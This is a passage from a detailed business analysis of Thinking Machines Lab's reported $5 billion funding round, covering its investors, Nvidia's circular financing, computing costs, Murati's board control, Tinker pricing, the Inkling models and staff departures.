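| Mirendil | About $1 billion | $5 billion (reported talks) | 3 months | About 5 times | Rojas |
| Cognition | $48 billion | $70–80 billion (under consideration) | 1–2 months | 1.5–1.7 times | Dina |

Thinking Machines Lab took longer than Modal to achieve about the same increase. But the table is biased towards success, because companies that cannot find investors at a higher price often do not raise money. The failed attempt at $50 billion in 2025 would not appear in it. The same bias affects broader figures, such as Cooley's finding that 87.5% of third-quarter deals were at a higher price than the company's previous round. The valuations also partly reflect the opinions of the same few investors, since Accel priced the Modal round and is reportedly pricing this one, and Nvidia has invested in several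 of these laboratories.

Anthropic is the only one of these companies whose shares have a public price. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 on 19 November, its first day of trading. They opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which made the company worth about $1.75 trillion, roughly $250 billion less than at the open. Two weeks earlier, according to Deutscher, Anthropic had been hoping for $1.5 trillion, while one of its shareholders had reportedly suggested closer to $1 trillion. Those estimates differed by a third even though the company's filing included detailed accounts. Thinking Machines Lab has published no accounts, and a handful of buyers would set its price in a single negotiation.

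## Who is investing, and what Nvidia gains

Accounts of Business Insider's November report name only one investor in the new round, Accel. *Mira Murati drejt një tjetër suksesi* (2026), published by the Albanian news site Realiteti, adds that the round could close soon, according to people familiar with the negotiations. Neither Accel nor Thinking Machines Lab has confirmed this, so the round has no confirmed investors. The other investors mentioned in coverage were either named in the September reports or had invested in the company earlier.

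| Investor | Status in the $5 billion round | Earlier investment |
|---|---|---|
| Accel | Reported as lead in September and November | Seed round |
| Nvidia | Reported in September, for about half the money; absent from accounts of the November report | Seed round, then an undisclosed sum in March 2026 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Earlier backer only | Led the seed round |
| AMD, Cisco, ServiceNow, Jane Street | Earlier backers only | Seed round |
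| Government of Albania | Earlier backer only | Seed round |
| Conviction Partners | Earlier backer only | Seed round, according to sources of Bloomberg Law |

There may be other existing shareholders, since Malik's list of seed investors in *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's AI Startup Raises $2B Seed Funding Round* ends with "among others". *Thinking Machines*, a profile by the research firm Sacra that covers events up to 5 November, still puts the company's total funding at $2 billion. This is only weak evidence that the new money has not arrived, because the total also leaves out Nvidia's investment in March.

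Earlier backers may be taking part without reporters knowing. The seed investors bought about 16.7% of Thinking Machines Lab. If they all had the right to keep that percentage and used it in full, they would buy 16.7% of the new shares for about $830 million. The other $4.2 billion would have to come from new investors or from existing shareholders who want a bigger stake.

### Accel as lead investor

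Accel's best-known investment is Facebook. The firm paid $12.7 million for 10% of the company in 2005, and the stake was worth $6.6 billion when Facebook went public in 2012. According to The Next Web's *Accel raises $5 billion for AI* (2026), the firm's April fundraising included $4 billion for a fund that invests in more mature companies and $650 million for a vehicle that invests alongside it. Accel planned to make 20 to 25 investments from the fund, averaging about $200 million each.

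An investment of that size would cover 4% of a $5 billion round and buy about 0.4% of Thinking Machines Lab. Accel can invest more than its average, or raise extra money from its own investors for this deal. But the round would be larger than the fund and the smaller vehicle combined, so other investors will probably supply most of the money. Accel's main contribution may be negotiating a price those investors will accept.

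Accel's recent record helps explain why it might accept a high valuation. It bought shares in Anthropic at a $183 billion valuation, and Anthropic ended its first day on the stock market in November at about $1.75 trillion, more than nine times as much. Accel's own gain is smaller because Anthropic issued new shares in between. Accel also invested in Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, at a $9.9 billion valuation in June 2025, and by March 2026 Cursor was reportedly discussing a valuation of around $50 billion.

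For the new investors to repeat this and make four times their money, Thinking Machines Lab would have to be worth about $180 billion, even if it never issued another share. Anthropic was worth roughly that much when Accel invested in it.

Accel already owns shares in Thinking Machines Lab, which affects what can be inferred from the price it agrees to. It has had more than a year to watch the company, and seed investors in a round that large normally receive regular accounts. If it buys more shares at about three times the seed price, it has presumably seen nothing alarming in those accounts. But Accel, like Andreessen Horowitz, would also gain on paper from a higher price.

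Even so, an insider has good reason not to overpay. Suppose Accel owns 0.5% of the company (the real figure is not public), and the business is really worth $20 billion, not $40 billion. Accel puts $200 million into the $5 billion round. The company is now worth $25 billion, including the new cash, and Accel's new shares are worth about $111 million, a loss of $89 million. Its old shares gain about $11 million because the other buyers overpaid too, so Accel is $78 million worse off overall, even if it reports a gain to its investors. The fund's managers may still like that paper gain, since they will probably raise their next fund years before anyone can sell the shares.

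If Accel pays this price, a well-informed investor thinks the shares are worth buying. An investor with no earlier stake might not pay the same, and the failed talks of the previous winter are a reason to wonder. The company was then asking for $50 billion or more, and nobody knows what those investors would have said to $40 billion, so The Next Web went slightly too far when it wrote that Accel has to want the deal at a price its peers had walked away from ten months earlier. A large investment by a newcomer with nothing to sell to the company would be better evidence for the price than Accel's.

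By contrast, when Accel led Modal's October round at a $15.75 billion valuation, a new investor seems to have set the price, and the existing investors agreed to pay it. In Stanciuc's account, Accel and the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins appear to have been new to Modal, and all of its existing investors also took part.

Modal and Thinking Machines Lab are also becoming competitors. Modal rents out processors that AI companies use to run and train their models, and it plans to launch more products for training and fine-tuning, which would bring it closer to Tinker. Venture capital firms used to avoid backing direct rivals, partly because they learn confidential information from each, but Accel already owns shares in Anthropic too. It probably expects enough demand for customised models to support several suppliers. It has better grounds than most for judging that, because it presumably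 studied Modal's accounts before investing, when Modal's usage had tripled in five months. But Modal's growth is only weak evidence of how much of the market Thinking Machines Lab will win.

### Nvidia as supplier and shareholder

Nvidia designs the processors on which most AI companies train and run their models. It is an important supplier to Thinking Machines Lab and one of its shareholders. On 10 March 2026, Thinking Machines Lab said it would deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, Nvidia's next generation of AI hardware, under a multiyear partnership, and that Nvidia had invested an undisclosed amount in the company.

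A gigawatt is the electrical power the machines need, now the usual measure of a very large computing project's size. Reuters' *AI startup Thinking Machines clinches capital and a major chip supply deal* compares it to the consumption of roughly 750,000 American homes. The company aims to begin deployment in early 2027 but gave no date for reaching the full gigawatt. Reuters wrote that the company would "procure" the processors, but the announcement uses the word "deploy", which leaves open whether it will own or rent the machines.

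The two companies also agreed to design systems for training models and running them for users on Nvidia's hardware. This could be valuable to Nvidia for years, because moving software tuned for one maker's processors to another's takes time and money. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI processors, has been a shareholder in Thinking Machines Lab since the seed round. The announcement does not include a requirement that Thinking Machines Lab buy only from Nvidia.

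By September 2026 Nvidia was reportedly discussing a further investment of $2.5 billion to $3 billion, a figure that came from Andreessen Horowitz's briefing to its own investors. At a post-money valuation of $45 billion, $2.5 billion would buy 5.6% of the company, in addition to whatever Nvidia already owns. If that money were added to a $5 billion round rather than included in it, the company would raise $7.5 billion at a post-money valuation of $47.5 billion, and Nvidia's new shares would amount to 5.3%.

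It is unclear whether Nvidia is still involved. Neither Realiteti nor the Chinese account of the November report names it as a buyer in the new round. Business Insider's sources may not have discussed Nvidia, or the journalists who relayed the story may have left it out. If Nvidia had withdrawn after September, Accel and Thinking Machines would have needed to find about $2.5 billion elsewhere within two months to keep the total at $5 billion. That makes it somewhat more likely that Nvidia stayed, but no known source said so in November.

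### How the money could return to Nvidia

If the September plan holds, Nvidia will pay $2.5 billion for new shares in Thinking Machines Lab. The lab will spend that money, along with the other investors' cash, on salaries, research and computing power. It can buy machines from Nvidia or from a manufacturer that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, or rent them from a cloud company that has bought chips from Nvidia, often with borrowed money. Either way, some of the $2.5 billion returns to Nvidia as sales.

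When a company spends Nvidia's investment on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia's reported revenue and profit rise, even though Nvidia supplied the money. Nvidia records the sale as revenue, but it does not record the investment as an expense because it receives shares in return.

This raises the price Nvidia can afford to pay for the shares. To use invented figures, suppose Nvidia buys $2.5 billion of shares and the company spends $2 billion of that money on computing power, of which $1.2 billion reaches Nvidia. If Nvidia keeps 70 cents of each dollar after the cost of making the chips, it earns $840 million. The shares have then cost it a net $1.66 billion, so it would break even if they were worth about a third less than it paid. Accel sells no chips and gets no such discount, so its agreement to a $40 billion valuation would be better evidence of the company's worth than Nvidia's, although Nvidia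 might be investing far more.

The discount is real only if the investment leads to extra orders. If Thinking Machines Lab would have spent the same amount on Nvidia hardware using someone else's money, Nvidia would have earned the $840 million anyway.

One reasonable explanation is that Nvidia is simply supporting a good customer. Thinking Machines Lab gives away the weights of its Inkling model, and anyone who runs the model needs processors, most likely Nvidia's. Similarly, The Next Web notes that every job on Tinker runs on hardware Nvidia has sold to somebody. According to the same article, Nvidia presents its involvement as support for American developers of open-source AI. It has a commercial reason to want them to succeed, because the largest AI laboratories can bargain hard over prices, and several already use or are developing other chips. If thousands of businesses run their own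 customised models, Nvidia will depend less on those few large buyers.

Shares are also a fairly safe way to finance a young company, because shareholders, unlike lenders, can't demand repayment at a bad moment and push the company into bankruptcy. If Thinking Machines Lab failed completely, Nvidia's loss would equal about 1% of its annual sales.

Critics worry more about Nvidia's pattern of investing in its customers than about this one investment. Reuters reported in March that Nvidia had recently invested $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic, both of which use its processors. Some analysts described a circular flow of capital and computing power and compared it to the technology bubble of the late 1990s. In those years, telecommunications equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent money to new telephone and internet companies, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment.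 The manufacturers reported strong sales for a while, but they lost both the loans and the orders when many of the customers ran out of money.

Nvidia holds shares rather than loans, but it could suffer a similar double loss, because its shares in an AI laboratory would fall in value at about the time the laboratory stopped buying chips. Many of its customers might also get into trouble at once, since they are all counting on the same growth in demand for AI. The Next Web reports that Nvidia appeared as a backer of Nscale, a data-centre company preparing to list its shares, two days after the update on Thinking Machines Lab. It argues that investors have so far treated this circular financing as growth and ignored the risk. Park (2026), in *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $40B Valuation*, sees a different danger, that Nvidia will come to decide which AI laboratories survive. That is plausible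 for Thinking Machines Lab if half of its round depends on one supplier.

Which side is right depends largely on whether businesses pay enough for customised models to cover the cost of the hardware. If they do, Nvidia's investment will have brought forward orders that made sense anyway, but otherwise the orders will last only as long as investors keep paying for them. Investors will almost certainly pay for most of Thinking Machines Lab's hardware in 2027, because the planned gigawatt would cost far more each year than the company now earns. Plenty of sound businesses have started that way, so this does not settle the argument. But any measure of AI demand based on Nvidia's sales should exclude the part that Nvidia financed, and its investments in OpenAI and Anthropic affect that adjustment much more than this one does.

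### What a gigawatt costs

Industry executives have said that one gigawatt of computing power can cost around $50 billion, according to Reuters. At that price, $5 billion would pay for 100 megawatts, a tenth of the planned gigawatt. If the company also still had all of its $2 billion seed round, it could pay for 14%. The estimate is rough, and Reuters does not say how much of it is for chips rather than buildings, cooling and power supplies.

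The circular-money argument has a limit, because Nvidia's $2.5 billion would cover only 5% of the gigawatt's cost. Nvidia would be investing in the hope that its support persuades other investors and lenders to pay the other 95%. If Nvidia's equipment accounted for 60% of the cost (again an assumption), the full project would bring it $30 billion in sales, 12 times its investment.

Raising $5 billion or $6 billion, which The Next Web called "a different proposition" from the $1 billion in the first reports, makes a real difference only if the company rents most of its machines. Even $6 billion cannot pay for a gigawatt of computing capacity if the company has to buy them.

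When an AI company rents, a cloud company pays the initial cost and recovers it over several years. Spreading the $50 billion evenly over five years, a rough guess at how long the hardware stays useful, gives $10 billion a year. If electricity, staff, interest and the cloud company's profit add 30%, the rent is about $13 billion a year. The real rent could differ a lot, since buildings last much longer than chips and cloud companies charge different prices.

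| Arrangement | Approximate cost | What $5 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Buying one gigawatt | $50 billion | 10% of it |
| Renting one gigawatt | $13 billion a year | Less than five months |
| Renting 100 megawatts | $1.3 billion a year | Nearly four years |

The round could therefore pay for a modest start in early 2027, and the company could add machines as it raises or earns more money, but the round could not pay for a full gigawatt for long. Renting also costs more in total than buying, and cloud companies usually want multi-year contracts because they borrow against the promised rent. Thinking Machines Lab would owe that rent even if it attracted few customers. A cloud company is more likely to accept a young company that has $5 billion in the bank and Nvidia as a shareholder, which may be one of the main practical benefits of the round.

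The company can recover some of the cost by selling computing time through Tinker. Sacra points out that the company must charge enough to cover its processors and technical staff, even though customers can take an open-weight model to another provider. Reuters reported that the company would use the new capacity mainly for training, and machines bring in no revenue while training its own models.

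### Murati's control over the company

In 2025 potential investors in the seed round saw documents that gave Murati one more board vote than all the other directors combined, according to The Information. On a board of five, if the other four directors had one vote each, she would have five of the nine votes. Investors could not outvote her by adding directors, because her votes would increase with the size of the board. The extra votes attached to the founders' shares would also make it hard for investors to replace the board.

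The other directors could not remove Murati without her vote. This may bother investors less than expected, because founders who cannot lose their jobs can follow a plan through a bad year. Accel made its most famous profit at Facebook, where the founder also kept voting control. But if Murati makes a serious mistake, her investors have few ways to stop her. The Next Web wrote in September that anyone investing at $40 billion would be relying on her judgement "with limited recourse".

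The documents date from the seed round, and the new investors may have asked for changes. Investors in preferred shares usually negotiate a right to block certain decisions, such as issuing shares that rank ahead of theirs or changing the charter in ways that hurt them. A founder with a majority on the board cannot override that right. It is not publicly known whether Accel or Nvidia would have one at Thinking Machines Lab.

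Shareholders can also go to court, but judges rarely punish a director for an honest decision that turned out badly. A lawsuit has a better chance if a controlling founder has made a deal with the company for personal gain. According to Sacra, Thinking Machines Lab is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. This would give Murati another defence if investors complained that she had passed up a profit. Under Delaware law, which governs most American startups of this kind, shareholders in a private company need at least 2% of the shares to sue over how directors have struck that balance. At a $45 billion valuation, 2% would cost $900 million. Nvidia's reported investment would be large enough, but $200 million from Accel would not be unless its earlier shares made up the difference.

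Investors have more power when the company next needs to raise money. Murati can outvote her directors, but she cannot make anyone buy shares, and talks to raise money at a $50 billion valuation failed despite her control. With $5 billion in hand and a $50 billion computing project ahead, she would probably have to raise more within a few years, and investors could then demand a lower share price or more say in how she runs the company. Nvidia would have additional influence because Thinking Machines Lab would still need its chips.

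## What the company sells and what it earns

Thinking Machines Lab makes its money from Tinker, charging customers to train and run models on hardware the company manages. It earns nothing from the weights of its Inkling models, as The Next Web points out.

The company launched Tinker on 1 October 2025 as a private test. Access was free at first, and usage charges were due to begin within weeks, according to eWeek's *Mira Murati's AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker*. The service opened to everyone in December. The company had no model of its own to offer until July 2026, so customers used Tinker to fine-tune models from other developers, such as Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

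### How Tinker works

A customer writes a short Python program and runs it on an ordinary computer. The program sends training examples to Tinker over the internet, along with commands to update the model's weights. It can also collect answers from the model, score them, and use the scores in the next round of training. This method, called reinforcement learning, suits tasks where a good answer is easier to recognise than to write.

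The customer also decides how fast the weights change and when to stop training. *Fine-Tuning Simplified* explains that Tinker coordinates the processors. This is hard because a large model does not fit on one processor and must be split across dozens, which have to stay synchronized.

Tinker leaves the model's original weights alone. It uses a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which adds a much smaller set of new weights and trains only those. A model stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers. If W is one of these tables, the adapted model uses

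W + BA

in its place, where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 32 columns wide and A is 32 rows high, they contain about 262,000 numbers between them, less than 2% as many. Many customers can therefore share one copy of the original model on the same machines, each with a small private set of extra weights, which keeps the company's costs down.

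When training ends, the customer has a checkpoint, a saved copy of the trained weights. They can pay to store and run it on Tinker, or download it and run it elsewhere.

### What customers pay

Tinker charges by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists three charges for each model. "Prefill" covers text given to the model, "sample" covers text it generates, and "train" covers text used to calculate changes to its weights. A customer who sends no text pays only for storage.

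In a hypothetical example, an insurer uses Tinker to train a model to assess claims, using 1,000 old claims of 2,000 tokens each. The model reads and assesses each claim 16 times, writing 4,000 tokens per attempt. In total, it reads 32 million tokens and writes 64 million, and Tinker then trains it on all 96 million.

| Model | Reading | Writing | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | $10 | $64 | $144 | $218 |
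| Inkling | $60 | $300 | $539 | $898 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $192 | $1,600 | $3,072 | $4,864 |

The reading charge would be lower in practice, because Tinker discounts text the model has already read (by 90% for Inkling 2 Small), but a real project would need several such rounds. Even so, an experiment on the company's newer model costs less than an engineer's pay for a day, so customers can afford to try things that may not work.

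Thinking Machines Lab's own demonstration cost about as much. According to 孙, the company had Inkling 2 Small fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B, a small Alibaba model, without help. Inkling 2 Small wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training methods and corrected its own mistakes. The job took 4 hours 17 minutes and cost $426. The company reported that the Alibaba model's prediction error on new data fell by about 15%.

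Most of the models on the price list come from other developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI, so the company still earns money if a customer prefers a competitor's model. Training its own Inkling 2 Small on long texts costs $3.00 per million tokens, compared with $4.98 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and $5.58 for GLM-5.3-Flash, two Chinese models that do about as much computation per token. Inkling 2 Small is also cheaper than the smaller model it replaced. Either Thinking Machines Lab has found a more efficient way to run it, or the company is accepting a lower profit margin to win customers for its own models.

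### The Inkling models

Both of the company's large models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights to process each token, whereas ordinary "dense" models use all of them. Many of the weights are divided into groups called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few experts for each token. Inkling, released on 15 July 2026, has 975 billion weights, or parameters, of which 41 billion (about 4%) are active for any one token. Inkling 2 Small, released on 5 November, has 594 billion, of which 17 billion (about 3%) are active. *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026) describes the 41 billion as the number used for a given task, but the router selects experts again for each token, so a long task may use most of the model.

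The design saves computation but not memory, because every expert has to stay in memory in case the router picks it. At two bytes per weight, Inkling needs almost 2,000 gigabytes of memory, far more than any single processor can hold. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would still require nearly 500 gigabytes. Most businesses that download Inkling therefore have to rent machines to run it, which gives Tinker a market even though the weights are free.

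Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. A smaller version, Inkling-Small, followed two weeks later. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), the smaller model performed about as well as Inkling at roughly a quarter of the size.

Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives the new model a score of 31 on the testing firm's Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge work, programming, science and general ability into one number. Inkling-Small scored 13. The best open-weight model when Inkling 2 Small came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, scored 46.

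| Model | Total weights | Active per token | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small | 276 billion | 12 billion | 13 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26 billion | 3 billion | 20 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 17 billion | 31 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 46 |

An 18-point gain in just over three months is large. On FrontierCode, a programming test, the score rose from 5% to 25%. Part of the gain comes from longer thinking, since the new model writes about four times as many tokens per task as Inkling-Small. The new model also makes fewer false statements, mainly because it declines more questions. On a factual knowledge test, it attempted 53% of the questions, down from 77%, while the share it answered correctly rose only from 32% to 34%.

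Artificial Analysis found that Inkling 2 Small would be the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China if its weights were published. That matters to customers who cannot or will not use Chinese models. Other customers have less reason to choose it. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) shows that the slightly smaller DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did better on four of the five coding tests run on both models.

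Inkling 2 Small also competes with closed models. It costs $1.18 per task on the index, far less than the $7.77 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which has the same score at its high setting. But according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scores 28 for $0.15 per task. A business that wants a cheap, capable model would probably choose Luna unless it expected to benefit from fine-tuning Inkling 2 Small.

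Thinking Machines Lab sells fine-tuning, but the index does not measure how well a model responds to it. The company tested this itself by using Tinker to train several models on an investment-analysis task built from public earnings calls, with the same data and method for each. It reports that Inkling 2 Small needed 75 training steps to reach the level Inkling-Small reached after 200, and finished with a higher score. The company averaged three runs of each Inkling model to reduce the effect of chance, but it also chose the task.

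Faster learning helps customers but reduces what the company earns from each job. If each step uses the same number of tokens, 75 steps on the new model cost about a third as much in training charges as 200 steps on the old one, so the company would need about three times as many jobs to earn the same revenue. The loss may be smaller than that, because customers pay more when a model writes longer answers.

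### Whether the promised weights came out

Inkling 2 Small launched with closed weights and was available only through Tinker. The company said it intended to publish the weights the following week, after outside specialists had finished testing the model's safety. It planned to release them under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software.

Thinking Machines Lab has probably released the weights of Inkling 2 Small, because its models page lists the model under the heading "Open weights, ready to tinker". The page also lists Inkling 2 Mini, which was released on 20 November, so the company has updated it since then. But a heading over a whole family of models is weaker evidence than a dated release notice, so a business that plans to run the model itself should check that it can download the files.

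The delay helped Thinking Machines Lab commercially, whatever the reason for it. Until the company published the weights, no other company could host the model, and customers could not download the versions they had trained. The company published the weights of Inkling 2 Mini at launch.

### Why give the models away?

A company that sells fine-tuning benefits when good base models are cheap and plentiful, because its customers need a model to fine-tune. The large laboratories that sell access to closed models lose customers to strong free models. By publishing Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab gives businesses a reason to try Tinker. It also gives up some income, but it would have struggled to earn that income because its models are not the strongest available.

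Open weights also reassure customers, who do not want to spend months adapting a model and then lose it because the supplier raises prices or withdraws it. Tinker had retired 20 models by mid-July 2026, including all its Llama models. Customers who can download their checkpoint can take it elsewhere, so they risk less by starting on Tinker.

Thinking Machines Lab also benefits by collecting data. OpenRouter's *Inkling Small*, a page on a marketplace for AI models, offers free access to Inkling-Small for use with software agents. In return, the company logs users' prompts and the model's answers, and uses them to improve its models and products. Records of agents doing real work are valuable for training, and the company would otherwise have to buy or create them.

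### How a rival can undercut Tinker

Inkling is an open-weight model, so competitors can sell access to it without sharing Thinking Machines Lab's cost of creating it. LLM Reference, a site that compares model prices, lists Inkling on Tinker at $1.87 per million tokens read and $4.68 per million written. The hosting company Baseten charges $1.00 and $4.05, or 47% and 13% less.

Thinking Machines Lab now also offers Inkling at the same $1.00 and $4.05, through a test version of a separate service for running models without fine-tuning them. The pages do not show which company set those prices first, but the identical prices suggest that one matched the other. Companies that sell the same thing usually match each other's prices, which tends to push prices down towards the cost of the machines.

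Customers can also do without a paid service. Hugging Face offers one-click setup of Inkling-Small on rented machines, according to its *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026). Inkling 2 Mini is small enough to run on a laptop, according to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026). *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Mini, a looped AI model* (Paul, 2026) lists free programs for running the model and others for fine-tuning it by reinforcement learning. One of the fine-tuning programs, AutoModel, comes from Nvidia, which can sell chips whether or not customers use Tinker.

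Competitors can copy a service that runs models more easily than one that trains them, so Tinker's main business is better protected than these examples suggest. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) estimates that Tinker costs two to four times as much as renting processors directly for small models that customers could run themselves, but is cheap for large mixture-of-experts models and occasional experiments. Huynh's employer, Beam, sells computing power and competes with Tinker, so it has a motive to make Tinker look expensive, but none to call it cheap for large models. A company that trains once a month would waste money renting its own machines, because they would sit idle the rest of the time. Tinker's heaviest users, who bring in the most revenue, have the strongest reason to leave, because a company that trains every day can hire engineers and rent its own machines.

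### What the company earns

Two revenue figures, both from unnamed people, appeared in September 2026. The Next Web cites TechCrunch for annualised revenue of more than $100 million, and The Information's Stephanie Palazzolo for a figure in the hundreds of millions. PYMNTS, citing The Information, gives "at least a few hundred million dollars".

Both figures can be right, since $300 million is more than $100 million. TechCrunch's source may have been cautious or had an older figure. The Next Web repeats RuntimeWire's warning that the higher figure comes from the company, through people close to it, and that no auditor has checked it. Those people may have wanted the new round to succeed at a high price, and a large revenue figure would help.

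Even if the figure is accurate, annualised revenue of $300 million can mean that the company earned $25 million in one month. A business that sells yearly subscriptions would probably earn similar amounts in the next 11 months, but Tinker's customers pay for what they use, and many stop when a model is good enough. A customer that spent $10 million on a training run that month would add $120 million to the annualised figure and might never return. The reports do not include the number of customers or how much the largest ones spend.

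The revenue multiple depends heavily on which report is closer to the truth.

| Annualised revenue | Revenue in an average month | Multiple at a $40 billion valuation |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $8 million | 400 |
| $300 million | $25 million | 133 |
| $500 million | $42 million | 80 |

The Next Web gives the same range, 80 to 400. The multiple is at most 400, because even the lower report put revenue above $100 million. It could be below 80, since "hundreds of millions" could mean more than $500 million. If PYMNTS's wording is accurate, $300 million is a sensible working figure for revenue, which makes the multiple about 133, more than eight times Modal's.

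A revenue multiple also doesn't account for costs. Thinking Machines has to pay for processors and electricity each time a customer uses Tinker. If those costs took half of Tinker's revenue, $300 million of sales would leave $150 million before salaries, research and training new models. The $40 billion valuation would be 267 times that amount.

The growth is still impressive. The company had no revenue when it closed its seed round in July 2025 and did not start charging for Tinker until that autumn. If it reached $300 million within a year, businesses and researchers clearly want the service, though some may be paying for it with money from their own investors.

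### Can Tinker sell that much?

The price list offers a rough check on the revenue reports. At $1.50 per million training tokens, the standard price for Inkling 2 Small, the company would have to process 200 trillion tokens a year to earn $300 million, more than four times the amount of data it used to train Inkling from scratch. Earning the same amount from jobs like the $426 demonstration would take about 700,000 jobs a year, or 1,900 a day.

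That is less implausible than it sounds, because the September figures predate Inkling 2 Small and came from models that mostly cost more. The same revenue would take 53 trillion tokens at Inkling's price of $5.61 per million tokens, or about 9 trillion at Kimi K3.1 Pro's price of $32. Customers also pay for reading and writing, which made up a third of the Inkling 2 Small bill in the insurance example. A few hundred customers spending about $1 million a year each would be enough, and some AI companies spend much more than that on training.

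Hardware would not be an obstacle either. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active weight for each token, so training a model with 17 billion active weights on 200 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If each processor manages 200 trillion useful operations a second (an assumption, and a modest one for current chips), about 3,200 of them could finish in a year. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour each, they would cost about $85 million. The check is therefore consistent with the reported revenue, but it suggests that the company needs either very heavy users or a great many small ones, and that its margin may be high enough for a rival to undercut its prices.

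Part of that margin has to pay for developing the models. Suppose creating a new Inkling model costs $100 million, another invented figure. Spread over 200 trillion tokens, that comes to $0.50 per million, a third of the price. A rival hosting the published weights wouldn't have that expense, so it could charge $0.50 less per million tokens and still make the same profit on each token.

### How much revenue would justify the price?

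Investors who buy at a $45 billion post-money valuation would triple their money if the company became worth $135 billion. To be worth that much at 20 times revenue, a multiple between those for Modal and OpenAI, the company would need $6.75 billion of revenue. That is 22.5 times the working figure of $300 million and 67.5 times $100 million.

Growing from $300 million to $6.75 billion in five years would require growth of about 86% a year. Doing it in three years would require about 182% a year, or nearly tripling annually. Some AI companies have grown that fast or faster, but usually with a product that a very large number of people use every day.

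These calculations assume that the company sells no more shares, which is unlikely given the cost of its planned gigawatt of computing power. If later rounds reduced the investors' stake by a fifth, the company would have to be worth about $169 billion for them to triple their money, which would require $8.4 billion of revenue at the same multiple. The required revenue depends just as much on the multiple, which usually falls as growing companies mature. At 10 times revenue, the company would need $13.5 billion of revenue even if it sold no new shares.

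Training charges alone are unlikely to produce revenue on that scale. At $1.50 per million tokens, earning $6.75 billion a year would require 4,500 trillion training tokens. A customer trains a model now and then but may run it thousands of times a day for years, so running customers' models is probably the larger market. Thinking Machines Lab has only begun to sell this as a separate service. Its test version covers three Inkling models, and businesses must join a waiting list to use it in their products.

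## Why the price rose although founders and engineers left

Between October 2025 and July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab lost many of the people its seed investors had backed, including four of its six co-founders and several of its first engineers. Even so, investors were discussing a price more than three times that of the seed round.

### Who left, and when

The table lists the departures for which reporters have given names.

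| Person | Role | Left | Went to | Later move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | Co-founder | October 2025 | Meta | Leaving Meta, September 2026 |
| Barret Zoph | Co-founder, chief technology officer | January 2026 | OpenAI | Google, August 2026 |
| Luke Metz | Co-founder | January 2026 | OpenAI | Meta, August 2026 |
| Sam Schoenholz | Founding team | January 2026 | OpenAI | None reported |
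| Lia Guy | Researcher | January 2026 | OpenAI | None reported |
| Ian O'Connell | Researcher | January 2026 | Not reported | None reported |
| Devendra Chaplot | Founding team | March 2026 | xAI | None reported |
| Joshua Gross | Founding engineer | March 2026 | Meta | None reported |
| Lilian Weng | Co-founder | July 2026 | OpenAI | None reported |

According to The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg reportedly offered about $1 billion for the whole company, and after Murati refused, Meta recruited the founding team one by one. The article puts Tulloch's pay at a reported $1.5 billion over six years, which would be more than Meta had bid for the company. But according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a Chinese report relaying The Wall Street Journal, Tulloch turned down a package that could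 have reached $1.5 billion with the highest bonuses and a strong share price, then joined some months later for an undisclosed amount. The second account is more specific and probably closer to the truth.

The largest group left in the week of 12 January 2026. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes a memo by Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business. Simo wrote that Murati fired Zoph on Wednesday, two days after he told her he was thinking of leaving. According to the technology publication Core Memory, Murati told her staff that the reason was "unethical conduct". Simo replied that OpenAI did not share those concerns and had been working on the hires for several weeks. Both accounts could be true, and neither side has published enough detail for an outsider to judge.

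Weng, by contrast, left for health reasons. Ramesh (2026), in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles*, reports that she had been ill more often and more severely over the previous seven months than at any other time in her life. She felt guilty about taking sick leave while colleagues were rushing to finish Inkling. Two days after she stepped down, OpenAI hired her to lead research into AI systems that help improve themselves. The role has clearer limits than a founder's. Her departure is therefore weak evidence that insiders no longer believed in the company, though Thinking Machines Lab still lost a senior researcher.

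Three of the four co-founders soon left the companies that hired them. Zoph and Metz each spent about seven months at OpenAI, and Tulloch spent about 11 at Meta. Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch had delayed his exit until Meta launched its new models and assistant. People who change employers this often may do so more because several rich companies want them than because of a fault in any one employer. Metz has not publicly explained either of his 2026 moves, according to The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back*.

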